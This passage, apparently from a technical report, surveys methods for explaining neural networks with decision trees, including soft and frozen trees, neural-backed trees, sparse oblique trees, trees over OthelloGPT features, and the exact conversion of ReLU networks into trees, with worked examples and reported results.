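*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, which dates from 2017, applies distillation to trees. Its method trains the tree by gradient descent, the procedure of small adjustments that also trains networks. This doesn't work for an ordinary tree. If the program moves a threshold slightly, usually nothing changes, and occasionally an applicant jumps to the other branch, so the program can't tell which direction is an improvement. A soft tree avoids the jumps by sending each case down both branches with certain probabilities. The probability of going right is

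p(x) = σ(β(xw + b))

Here x is the input, w contains one weight for each feature, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Each question is therefore an oblique split that can involve every feature. The number β controls how sharp the split is. If xw + b is 0.5, the probability of going right is 62% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 10.

The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. Each leaf's distribution over the answers, such as 90% "refuse" and 10% "approve", is the same for every case. Neural-backed decision trees, which use features from inside a network, also multiply probabilities along each path.

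Training compares each leaf's distribution with the target probabilities. The measure is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match, and each leaf counts in proportion to its path probability:

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_k t_k log Q_ℓk

P_ℓ(x) is the probability of reaching leaf ℓ, t_k is the target probability of answer k, and Q_ℓk is the leaf's probability for that answer. This formula follows the paper's verbal description because the printed equation takes the logarithm of the whole weighted sum, which is negative and so has no real logarithm.

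Suppose the target for an applicant is an 80% probability of refusal, and the tree has two leaves, one predicting a 90% probability of refusal and the other 30%. Their cross-entropies with the target are 0.54 and 1.03. If the applicant has a 75% probability of reaching the first leaf, the loss is 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 1.03 = 0.67. Gradient descent can reduce the loss by raising the applicant's probability of reaching the first leaf or by moving either leaf's prediction closer to 80%. It adjusts all the questions and leaves at once, whereas CART and TREPAN choose one question at a time.

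A question can get stuck if it sends nearly every case the same way. The curve σ is almost flat there, so small changes to the weights have hardly any effect. To prevent this, Frosst and Hinton add a penalty for each question:

−λ(0.5 log α + 0.5 log(1 − α))

α is the average share of cases that go right, with each case weighted by its probability of reaching the question, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An even division costs 0.69λ, and a 99-to-1 division costs 2.31λ. The strength halves with each level down the tree, because a question near the bottom may have to separate a common digit from a rare one, and an even division would then be wrong.

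### Accuracy of the distilled tree

In 2017, a soft tree of depth 8 trained on the correct labels recognised at most 94.45% of the MNIST test digits. The distilled tree reached 96.76%, closing about half the gap to the network's 99.21%. Distillation also raised accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60% at predicting the outcome of a Connect Four game from a position. At identifying capital letters from a table of measurements, it raised accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, still far below the 95.9% of the group of networks that supplied the probabilities.

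All these figures are accuracies, and the paper does not report fidelity. For MNIST, however, the accuracies imply that fidelity is between 95.97% and 97.55%. The lower bound is the smallest share of images that the tree and the network could both classify correctly. The upper bound assumes that they make the same mistake every time the network is wrong. For the letters, the same calculation gives a wider range, from 76.9% to 85.1%.

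Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a mixture of the network's probabilities and the correct labels, which makes sense because they wanted to use the tree in place of the network. They write that the tree imitates the network's outputs but "works in a completely different way". An analyst who wants to explain the network should leave the labels out, since they lower the tree's fidelity to the network.

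### The length of one explanation

To explain an answer, Frosst and Hinton list the questions on the path to the leaf. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so each question has 784 weights. A path through the depth-8 tree has eight questions, so one explanation contains 6,272 weights and eight constants.

The paper displays each question's weights as a picture, or filter, whose bright and dark areas show which pixels count towards which branch. Some filters are easy to interpret. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one separates 3s from 8s using the pixels in the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. In the Connect Four tree, the first filter separates games with pieces at the edges from games with pieces in the centre. But a picture gives only a general idea of the question. To check which way a particular digit goes, the reader would still have to multiply each of the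 784 brightness values by its weight and add up the results, and do this eight times. This means the tree is not simulatable in Lipton's sense, even for a single case.

The explanation is this short only if the tree predicts from its most probable leaf. The tree can also average the distributions of all its leaves, weighted by their path probabilities. Averaging gave slightly better accuracy, but it makes the prediction depend on every question in the tree. A full tree of depth 8 has 255 questions, so the explanation grows from 6,272 weights to 199,920. Frosst and Hinton used the single leaf to keep the explanation short.

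Even when a single leaf gives the prediction, the path to it may not be the whole explanation. Suppose the first question sends a case left with a probability of 60% and right with a probability of 40%. The next question on the left splits the 60% evenly, so each leaf has a probability of 30%. The next question on the right splits the 40% 90 to 10, which gives leaves of 36% and 4%. The most probable leaf is on the right, although the first question gave the left a higher probability. The path to that leaf doesn't show why it was the most probable, because that also depends on the questions on the other side of the tree.

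A simpler rule is to take only the more probable branch at every question, so the input follows a single path, as in an ordinary tree. In this example, that path leads left. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) says this method takes the least computation and is usually the easiest to interpret, but is somewhat less accurate.

### Freezing the tree

Freezing turns a soft tree into a hard one. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, Moayyedi and Yang (2026) freeze a tree by replacing each branch probability with a test of whether xw + b is greater than zero, and each leaf's distribution with its most probable answer.

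They measured the cost on 10,000 artificial data points with two features and four classes, using trees with 63 questions trained on the correct labels. The result depends heavily on β, which the paper reports as its inverse, a temperature.

| β during training | Accuracy of soft tree | Accuracy after freezing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| 1 throughout | 90.35% | 83.10% |
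| 100 throughout | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Rising from 0.01 to 100 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Rising from 1 to 100 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

With β at 1, the tree learns well but relies on blending its leaves, so it loses seven percentage points when frozen. With β at 100, the splits are nearly hard from the start, so the tree loses little when frozen, but it learns poorly. Raising β gradually from 1 to 100 during training solves both problems.

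The frozen questions still combine several features. To get questions about a single feature, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps only the feature with the largest weight and divides the threshold by that weight. Suppose a loan question is whether 0.6 × debt + 0.5 × missed payments exceeds 0.55, with both features scaled to run from 0 to 1. The converted question is whether debt exceeds 0.55 / 0.6 ≈ 0.92. An applicant with 0.5 for debt and 0.8 for missed payments scores 0.70 on the original question, so the conversion changes their answer from yes to no.

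This conversion can make a tree much worse at imitating its teacher. In *CDT*, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) trained soft trees to imitate a hand-written controller that balances a pole on a cart. The trees chose the same action as the controller about 94% of the time before the conversion and 50% after it, no better than guessing between the two possible actions. One good rule for this task adds three times the pole's angle to its angular speed, which a question about a single feature can't express. On a simulated moon landing, agreement fell from 85–89% to 52–63%.

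Ding and colleagues also compared the weights of trees from repeated training runs. On the moon-landing task, the average distance between two trained trees was 0.50, compared with 0.92 between a trained tree and a random one. The distance between the trained trees and the controller they had imitated, which the researchers rewrote as a tree, was 0.84. Trees with different weights can compute similar things, so these distances don't prove that the trees decide differently, but the caution about reading much into a single question also applies to a single filter.

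Training a hard tree from the start avoids the loss from converting a soft one. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on a pendulum task where scores closer to zero are better. A soft tree scored −310 before conversion and −1,343 after it, while a tree that was hard throughout training scored −323. These trees learned the task through rewards, not by imitating a network. To imitate a network, an analyst can also grow an ordinary hard tree from the network's answers. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) tried this for a network that drives a car up a hill using only the car's position and speed. The hard trees' fidelity kept rising up to depth 9, the greatest depth tested, while the soft trees' fidelity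 peaked at depth 5. Soft trees deeper than 7 had more adjustable numbers than the network.

### A heat pump and a bridge

A soft tree can still be a useful controller after it is converted to an ordinary tree, which tests one feature at each node. *Distill2Explain* (Gokhale, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2024) distilled a network that controls a home battery into soft trees and converted them to ordinary ones. The approach outperformed simple rule-based policies by about 20–25%.

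A soft tree normally has every possible question down to its full depth, even where the network's behaviour is simple. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) describes a program that trains one question at a time. It finds the leaf whose distribution differs most from the network's, adds a question there, and leaves the earlier questions unchanged. The tree can therefore be deeper in some places than in others.

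The network in this study chose among five power levels for a simulated heat pump, based on the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature. The researchers built trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 questions and tested them on 14 days of data. Once the trees had enough questions, the asymmetric ones earned rewards closer to the network's than full trees of the same size. But the researchers didn't report how often the trees and the network chose the same power level, or how much converting the trees to single features reduced performance. They also assumed that fewer questions make a tree easier to interpret, without testing this on people.

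In their bridge study, Moayyedi and Yang reduced their tree much further. The task was to choose each year whether to do nothing to steel girders or to maintain, repair, rehabilitate or replace them, given the share of girders in each of four states of wear. The soft tree began with 1,023 questions. During training, a penalty on the size of the weights drove many weights towards zero. After freezing the tree, they pruned the questions whose weights were all negligible and then cleaned what was left.

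A single question remained. The tree recommends repair if

5.72 × (share in the best state) − 0.663 × (share in the second-best state) ≤ 3.88

and maintenance otherwise. In practice, this means repair unless roughly 70% of the girders are in the best state. Over 1,000 simulations, the average lifetime cost was 1,594 units with this rule, 1,577 with the full soft tree and 1,541 with a neural network. Individual simulations varied so much that the small increase from freezing and pruning may be due to chance. The rule is also easy to amend. When the researchers added rehabilitation for bridges with more than 10% of their girders in the worst state, the average cost in a new set of simulations was 1,561, compared with 1,591 without the addition.

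However, the tree and the network learned the task separately, so the tree isn't a surrogate for the network. The study compares their costs but not their choices. The one-question tree never recommends doing nothing, rehabilitation or replacement, while the network may recommend any of the three. The tree therefore couldn't explain why the network recommended replacing a particular girder.

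## Building the tree on features inside the network

Nearly all the trees described so far test the network's inputs, such as a debt ratio, a pole's angle or the share of worn girders. Each of these means something to a reader, but a single pixel doesn't. If the cat in a photograph sits ten pixels further to the left, pixel 4,071 may show the wall behind it, and the answer to "Is pixel 4,071 brighter than 0.6?" may change even though the photograph still shows a cat. Single words are only a little better. A tree for film reviews that splits on the word "good" sends "a good film" and "not a good film" down the same branch.

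The network has already dealt with this problem. Its layers turn the pixels into features that respond to edges, textures or parts of objects, and the last layers work out the answer from those features. An analyst can therefore cut the network in two:

z = F(x), answer = g(z)

F computes the features z from the input x, and g is the rest of the network. The tree takes z as its input and imitates only g.

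This approach leaves F unexplained. A question about feature 212 is no clearer than one about pixel 4,071 until someone finds out what feature 212 responds to, and it may respond to both lipstick and wild boars. *From Embeddings to Equations* (2025), which fits short equations instead of trees to features from inside a network, acknowledges the same limit and says that a separate method has to trace the important features back to words or image regions.

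When the inputs are named columns in a table, the analyst can group the inputs instead of using features inside the network. Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019), in *Concept Tree*, changed TREPAN so that all the conditions in one m-of-n question come from one group of related variables, such as labour-market figures. They tested this on 134 monthly indicators of the US economy, with trees that imitated a random forest, not a neural network. With three conditions per question, the trees with expert-chosen groups agreed with the forest in 76% of cases and TREPAN's trees in 72%. With one condition, the grouped trees agreed in 65% and TREPAN's in 74%. The results varied too much between test rounds for either difference to mean much, and the only evidence that the grouped trees are easier to read is the judgement of economists. Grouping avoids an arbitrary choice between variables that rise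 and fall together, but it can't show which of them the model uses.

### Where to cut the network

How much a tree leaves unexplained depends on where in the network its features come from. Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, grew a separate tree for every layer of networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had ten hidden layers of 100 ReLU units. A ReLU unit is on if its output is above zero and off otherwise, and an image's activation pattern is the record of which units are on for that image. Each split in a tree tested only whether a particular unit was on. Mouton and Davel trained the trees on the correct digits, which were also the networks' outputs because the networks classified every training image correctly.

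| Layer | Different patterns among 55,000 images | Questions in the tree | Tree's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 7 | 161 | 9 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

A tree needs at least nine questions to separate ten digits. The tree for layer 7 can be that small because the earlier layers have already sorted the images, so that most images of the same digit share a few patterns. The tree for layer 1 leaves out much less of the network, but its 4,682 questions are too many for a person to read.

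Mouton and Davel help readers interpret a question by showing the average of the training images on each side of it. In one network, unit 66 in the last hidden layer is on only for zeros, while other units are on for several digits. These averages show which digits a unit separates, but not how the nine layers before it recognised them.

### TreeView

Several units often respond to much the same thing, and a tree may pick one of them when another would have worked as well. *TreeView* (Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2016) therefore first groups hidden units that have similar activations across the training examples. Each group is called a factor. Within each factor, it then clusters the examples, so that examples producing similar activations in those units get the same label. With five factors, every example gets five labels, such as "cluster 2 in factor 1" and "cluster 4 in factor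 2". Finally, it grows an ordinary decision tree on these labels to imitate the network.

The display shows how the path through this tree rules out classes until one remains. It has a column for each class and a row for each factor on the path, and it marks the classes that each factor eliminates.

The paper demonstrates its method once, on 2,310 small patches of outdoor photographs in seven classes. The inputs were 19 measurements of each patch, and the network had three hidden layers. For one correctly classified patch, the first factor ruled out grass, path, sky and window, but it took three more to rule out cement. For a misclassified patch of window, the factors failed to separate window from foliage. A developer could use this kind of failure to decide which classes need better training examples.

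Thiagarajan and colleagues report accuracies of 96% and 94% but don't make clear which is the network's. If both were measured on the same examples, the fidelity is between 90% and 98% either way.

A more serious problem is that the program finds a new patch's path through the tree without using the network's activations for that patch. For each factor, it trains a random forest to predict the cluster label from the 19 input measurements, and these predictions determine the path. The displayed path therefore comes from random forests, which are hard to read themselves, and it could differ from the path that the real activations would give.

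### Neural-backed decision trees

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2021) builds a "neural-backed decision tree" from the weights in the last layer of a classifier. That layer has a weight vector (a list of weights) for each class, and the class's score is the sum of the features weighted by that vector.

Each class becomes a leaf and keeps its weight vector. A clustering program joins the classes with the most similar vectors, then joins the resulting groups, until all the classes are in one tree. Each inner node i gets the average of the vectors of the leaves below it:

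n_i = (1 / |L(i)|) Σ w_k

where L(i) is the set of those leaves and the sum runs over them. To classify an image with features x, the program calculates a probability for each child j of a node:

p(j) = exp(n_j · x) / Σ_m exp(n_m · x)

The sum is over all children m of that node. As in a soft tree, the program multiplies the probabilities along each path and chooses the leaf with the highest product.

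In an invented example with two features, the weight vectors are (1, 0) for cat, (0.8, 0.6) for dog and (−0.6, 0.8) for truck. Cat and dog are the most similar, so they form a group whose vector is their average, (0.9, 0.3). An image with the features (2, 1) scores 2.0 for cat, 2.2 for dog and −0.4 for truck. At the root, the group scores 2.1 and truck scores −0.4, which gives the group a probability of 92%. Inside the group, dog gets 55% and cat 45%. The tree and the original layer both predict "dog", and the tree's path probability for dog is 51%.

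The group's score of 2.1 is the average of 2.0 and 2.2. This always holds, because averaging the vectors averages the scores. Each question in the tree therefore compares the average scores of two groups of classes, and the class with the highest score can lose if the rest of its group scores low. If an image scores 5 for cat, −3 for dog and 2 for truck, the original layer chooses cat. The average for cat and dog is 1, so the tree gives truck a probability of 73% and chooses it instead.

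Wan and colleagues reduce this problem by training the network with an additional loss:

a × (error of the network's probabilities) + b × (error of the tree's probabilities)

Both errors are cross-entropies with the correct label. The weight b starts at zero because the averages mean little while the class vectors are still close to random. During training, b grows and a shrinks. After this training, the tree's accuracy is close to the original network's or higher, as these results show. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

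| Images | Type of network | Original network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | WideResNet | 97.62% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 94.97% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR100 | WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.97% |
| CIFAR100 | ResNet18 | 75.92% | 77.09% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 77.23% | 76.60% |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 60.76% | 61.26% |

A conventional decision tree built on ResNet18's features reached only 64.45% accuracy on CIFAR100. These are very good results for someone who wants an accurate classifier that ends in a tree.

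### What a neural-backed tree explains

The tree is less impressive as an explanation of a network. It replaces only one of ResNet18's 18 layers with weights and takes the output of the other 17 as given. Its questions only compare averages of class scores, so it adds nothing to those scores except a grouping of the classes. It can show that the network gave "animal" a high probability and split it almost evenly between cat and dog, but not what in the picture looked like an animal.

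The program adds names such as "animal" after building the tree. It looks up the classes below a node in WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, and takes the closest category they share. For cat and dog, this is "mammal". But the program groups classes using the network's weights, which tends to put classes that look alike together, and a bird against the sky may look more like a plane than a cat. Wan and colleagues note that WordNet has no suitable category for fish and boats, which both appear in water, or for pencils and wires, which are both cylindrical. They report that their trees contain many such groups.

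They also tested the names on images from classes the network had not been trained on. A turtle, for example, should go to the "animal" side of a question about animals and vehicles. The tree sent 75% of images from 71 new classes to the correct side, compared with 66% for the original network's answers. On a question about carnivores and hoofed animals, the tree was correct for 68% of images and the network for 51%. So the names are better than arbitrary, but a reader who takes "animal" literally will be wrong about a quarter of these images. Participants in the paper's surveys used paths with such names to judge the network's answers.

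The additional loss changes the network's weights, so the tree describes the changed network rather than the original. On CIFAR100, the loss raised the accuracy of ResNet18's own last layer from 75.92% to 76.96%, so at least 1% of its answers changed, and possibly many more. A hospital that wants to understand a network already in use can't apply this loss without replacing the network. If it builds the tree without the loss, the tree may often disagree with the network. On CIFAR100, such a tree was correct for 61.93% of images and the network for 75.92%, so the tree's fidelity was at most 86%. Wan and colleagues don't report fidelity for the trees built with the loss either.

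### Naming the features first

Some newer methods choose the named concepts before they build the tree. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) has a training objective similar to that of neural-backed trees, but it puts named concepts into the nodes and learns the hierarchy during training. Other methods start from a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts a list of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then works out the answer from them. This second step is often a small neural network, which makes it a good candidate for replacement by a tree. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) distils it into a tree-based model and uses the result to choose which concepts a person should check.

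*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree that handles only some cases and leaves the rest to an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, a tree of depth 8 over yes-or-no concepts matched the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model whose second step had 60,000 parameters. But the tree explained only 57% of the cases. For the other 43%, the ordinary network predicted the species straight from the photograph. This seems more honest than giving every bird a path through the tree, even a bad one. The method still doesn't explain how a network recognises a concept in the pixels.

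Zhang first modifies the network so that each late feature responds to one part of an object, and a person then names the parts. For a particular picture, the network's score is approximately a weighted sum of these features, so the program can calculate that, say, a bird's head contributed 2.32% and its feet 0.72%. To build the tree, the program starts with a leaf for every training picture of the animal and repeatedly merges pictures with similar contributions. A new picture goes to the node whose weights most resemble its own, so the result isn't quite a decision tree in the usual sense, which would sort pictures by a series of questions.

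The tree's accuracy does not show how well it accounts for the network's reasons. In tests on 30 kinds of animals, the second level of the tree had about five nodes on average. With only these nodes, the tree classified 94.4% of pictures correctly, close to the network's 96.7%. But the overlap between the contributions it gave and those calculated for the individual picture was only 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match. At the hundredth level, with about 400 nodes, the overlap rose to 0.65 while accuracy fell to 88.7%.

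### Sparse oblique trees

Changing features inside the network is a better way to test whether a tree has picked the right ones. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, did this with VGG16, an image classifier, on 16 ImageNet classes. They kept the layers that compute its 8,192 late features and trained a tree to imitate the layers after them. The tree uses oblique splits in which most of the weights are zero.

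CART can't build such a tree well because it chooses one question at a time and never revisits it. Hada and colleagues used Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), which starts with a complete tree of random questions and improves them one by one. For each training case that reaches a question, TAO checks which branch leads to the right answer. It then adjusts the question's weights to send as many cases as possible down the better branch for each case, while a penalty on large weights drives many weights to zero. TAO works from the bottom of the tree to the top and repeats this pass several times. If all of a question's weights reach zero, every case goes the same way, so TAO deletes the question.

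VGG16 had an error of 6.79% on new images. A tree with 19 questions used 1,366 of the features (17%) and had an error of 7.90%. A stronger penalty gave a tree with one leaf per class, which used 408 features (5%) and had an error of 9.56%.

Hada and colleagues then set all the features that the larger tree did not use to zero and ran the rest of the network as usual. Its answers barely changed. They also used the tree to steer the network. A case goes right at a question if

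w · z + b ≥ 0

where w contains the weights, z the features and b a constant close to zero. Suppose w is (2, −1, 0) and z is (1, 3, 5). The sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so the case goes left. If the researchers set the second feature to zero, the sum is 2 and the case goes right. ReLU features are never negative, so the same change sends every other picture right as well. By combining such changes along a path, they can direct all pictures to one leaf.

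They made these changes in the network itself, where the original layers still produce the answer. If the tree had found features that only correlate with the ones the network uses, changing them would alter the tree's answer but not the network's. In most cases the network's answer changed as the tree predicted. Changing about 200 features was enough to make the network give the same answer for nearly every picture. Preventing a particular answer also worked well, though the network still gave that answer for some pictures.

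This is much stronger evidence than fidelity, and it addresses the problem in the bank example, where the tree splits on missed payments but the network uses overdrafts. But it shows only that the chosen features are sufficient, and the network may still normally use the others. If the features are highly redundant, as the paper suggests they may be, another tree might use a different set that works equally well. Setting hundreds of features to zero may also put the later layers in a state that no real picture produces.

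The tree with one leaf per class grouped warplanes, airliners, school buses, fire engines and sports cars together, and put speedboats and container ships with killer whales, bald eagles and coral reefs. Goldfish, which the training pictures show in bowls, were on their own. Hada and colleagues suspect that the network relies on backgrounds and might misclassify an eagle on a road. They didn't test it on pictures of eagles on roads, so this is still a hypothesis, but it is a useful one that the tree made easy to think of.

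In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán applied the method to small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. Their tree had 11 questions and an error of 11.7%, about one percentage point more than the network's. Trees with one feature per question did far worse. The best CART tree had 5,567 nodes and an error of 23.4%. But the 11-question tree is still too complex for anyone to step through by hand, because its questions contain 1,298 non-zero numbers, an average of 118 each.

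Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán could at least identify which part of the image each question in the tree depends on, because each late feature in this kind of network depends on a known region. The question that separates shoes from bags relies mostly on the top left, where a bag usually has a corner and a shoe has nothing. When they drew the missing corner on an oddly shaped bag that the network had misclassified as a shoe, the network classified it correctly. This is only one image, and, as they admit, knowing which region a feature depends on does not establish what the feature responds to there.

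### Language models and Othello

A program can name a language model's internal features by translating its internal states into words, an option that image networks lack. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for small language models that classify texts, for example as spam or as positive or negative reviews. At each position in a text, the program lists the words that the model's internal state points to most strongly. The list can include "worse" and "amazing" even if neither word appears in the text. The program then selects the words that best separate the model's answers and fits a rule to them.

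Some of the rules are short combinations of AND and OR, which are not trees but could be redrawn as small ones. Others are scorecards that add up points for each word. On six yes-or-no tasks, scorecards with one internal word agreed with the model in 76.7% of cases on average, and those with 16 words in 88.8%. Single words that occur in the text explain the model less well. On five of the tasks, 16 internal words gave 91.6% agreement with the model, while 32 words from the text gave 74.6%.

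The scorecards describe the model worst where it makes mistakes, which matters to an auditor. They agreed with the model's answer in only 66.2% of the 281 cases where that answer was wrong. The names in the rules can also mislead, because "NOT worse" means only that the program did not find "worse" on its list, not that the text expresses the opposite.

Other researchers use trees to explain the features themselves, which all the methods above leave unexplained. They have worked mainly with the board game Othello, where anyone can describe the position exactly. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that had learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves. For each unit, they trained a tree of depth 4 to predict its activation from the board. The trees split on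 whether a square was empty or held the player's or the opponent's piece, which move came last, and which pieces it had flipped. In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 units with an R² above 0.7. One such unit might be active when a particular move is legal because of a row of pieces along a diagonal.

The network still predicted legal moves well when Singh and colleagues replaced the well-predicted units with the outputs of their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the units. They also switched off only the units whose trees tested for one pattern. Away from the centre of the board, the probability of the move that this pattern makes legal dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. So the units identified using the trees matter for these patterns. But the probability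 stayed above that level in more than 90% of positions, so the network has other ways of recognising the move.

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is hard to describe with a small tree. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures by re-expressing a layer's activations in a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A master's thesis by a different Zhang (2026), *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, combined them with decision trees on a smaller Othello board. It also used transcoders, which approximate the computation of part of a layer with a similarly large set of features. The trees used a hand-written list of yes-or-no facts about the game to predict when a feature was active.

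Trees described 58.1% of the transcoder features in the first layer almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99, but only 1.8% in the sixth. For the sparse autoencoders, the share fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. The thesis attributes part of the difficulty to the list of facts, which was inadequate for 13–20% of the features. The late features are closest to the network's answer, where Mouton and Davel's trees needed only nine questions, so the features that would make the shortest tree in this network are also the hardest to describe.

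None of this work produces a decision tree for a general-purpose language model's answers. Othello has fixed rules and at most 64 squares, so the facts about a game can be listed, but nobody has a comparable list for everything people write about.

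## Converting a network exactly into a tree

A network with ReLU units can be converted into a tree that gives exactly the same output for every possible input. This tree needs no training, because all its questions follow from the network's weights. The trees described so far only approximate a network, or at best match it exactly on altered copies of one picture.

### From units to questions

For a given activation pattern, each ReLU unit outputs either its total unchanged or zero, so every step in the network multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. Together, these steps compute one linear function, a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant, for all inputs that share the pattern. A tree can find an input's pattern by testing one unit at a time.

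An invented network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two units in its first layer (a and b) and one in its second (c):

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2)

c = max(0, a − 2b + 1)

score = 3c − 1

The tree first tests whether a is on, meaning x₁ − x₂ is above zero. It then tests whether b is on, meaning x₁ + x₂ − 2 is above zero. The test for c depends on these two results. If a and b are both on, c's total is (x₁ − x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + 1, which simplifies to −x₁ − 3x₂ + 5. If only a is on, the total is x₁ − x₂ + 1.

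| a | b | Question about c | Score if c is on | Score if c is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Is −x₁ − 3x₂ + 5 > 0? | −3x₁ − 9x₂ + 14 | −1 |
| On | Off | Is x₁ − x₂ + 1 > 0? | 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 2 | −1 |
| Off | On | Is −2x₁ − 2x₂ + 5 > 0? | −6x₁ − 6x₂ + 14 | −1 |
| Off | Off | Is 1 > 0? | 2 | −1 |

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0, the network computes a = 3, b = 1, c = 2 and a score of 5. The tree follows the first row, where −3 + 5 is above zero, and that row's leaf gives −9 + 14 = 5.

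The tree has eight leaves, and each contains a formula instead of a finished answer. For a yes-or-no decision, the tree needs a final question that compares the score with the threshold. Two of the leaves are unreachable. In the second row, x₁ − x₂ is positive because a is on, so adding 1 can't make it negative. In the last row, 1 is always above zero. Cleaning removes both.

The same calculation works for any number of layers. Let D be a table with a 1 on its diagonal for each unit of layer i that is on, a 0 for each that is off, and zeros everywhere else. Then the weights and constants that apply directly to the original inputs are

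Ŵ_(i+1) = W_(i+1) D_i Ŵ_i

b̂_(i+1) = W_(i+1) D_i b̂_i + b_(i+1)

starting from the first layer's own weights and constants. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, calls Ŵ the effective weight matrix. Each of its rows gives the question for one unit, and the output layer's row gives the formula at the leaf. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, had already worked out these leaf formulas, which they call local linear models, without arranging them in a tree. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an exactly equivalent tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network, and names finding and storing all the regions as the challenge.

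### How many leaves

The tree has one level for each hidden unit, and each path from root to leaf is one activation pattern, as *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) describes for controllers. A network with n hidden units gives a tree of depth n with up to 2ⁿ leaves. The small network from the start of the report, with 20 inputs and two layers of 64 units, could have 3.4 × 10³⁸ leaves, although it contains only 5,569 numbers. The network is much smaller than the tree because its branches share weights, while the tree writes out each branch separately. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses this sharing to represent large trees compactly, by training networks in which M units stand for an oblique tree with 2^M leaves.

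Most of these patterns may be impossible. Sudjianto and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two units in the first layer and four in the second. Six units allow 64 patterns, but only 22 occur. The first layer's units divide the plane of possible inputs into quarters. Where both are on, the second layer's four units divide the quarter into 11 pieces with four lines. In each of the two quarters where only one is on, they make five pieces. Where both are off, the second layer receives only zeros, so the quarter stays whole.

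Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give a general estimate. A typical network with n hidden units and d inputs, where n is much larger than d, has about

nᵈ / d!

activation patterns, however many layers the units are spread over. For 96 units and two inputs, this gives 4,608, compared with a theoretical maximum of 2⁹⁶. Their proof covers networks with random weights, as before training. To see whether training changes the number, they made networks memorise random labels for random points, a task that rewards having many patterns. The number rose, but only by a small factor.

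This helps much less when there are many inputs. For 128 units and 20 inputs, the formula still gives about 6 × 10²³. When a network has more inputs than hidden units, such as a small network for 784-pixel images of digits, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is again 2ⁿ.

### A network that squares numbers

Aytekin gives an example of an exact tree that is small enough to read. He trained a network with one input, x, and two hidden layers of two units each to output x², using 5,000 values of x between −2.5 and 2.5. The units were leaky ReLUs, which multiply a negative total by 0.3 instead of replacing it with zero. Leaky ReLUs still have two linear pieces, so the conversion works the same way.

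The network's four hidden units give a tree with 16 leaves. Because the only input is x, every test compares x with a number, which makes impossible branches easy to spot. The first layer tests whether x is below −1.16 and whether it is below 0.32. No number is both below −1.16 and at least 0.32, so four leaves can be removed. When x is 0.32 or more, the second layer tests whether x is above 1 and whether it is below −0.1, and the latter is never true. Between −1.16 and 0.32, only one of the two second-layer tests matters, and below −1.16 neither does. Removing all the impossible branches reduces the tree to five leaves.

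| Range of x | Network's output | Example | Network | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 | x = −2 | 4.12 | 4 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 | x = 0 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 | x = 0.2 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 | x = 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
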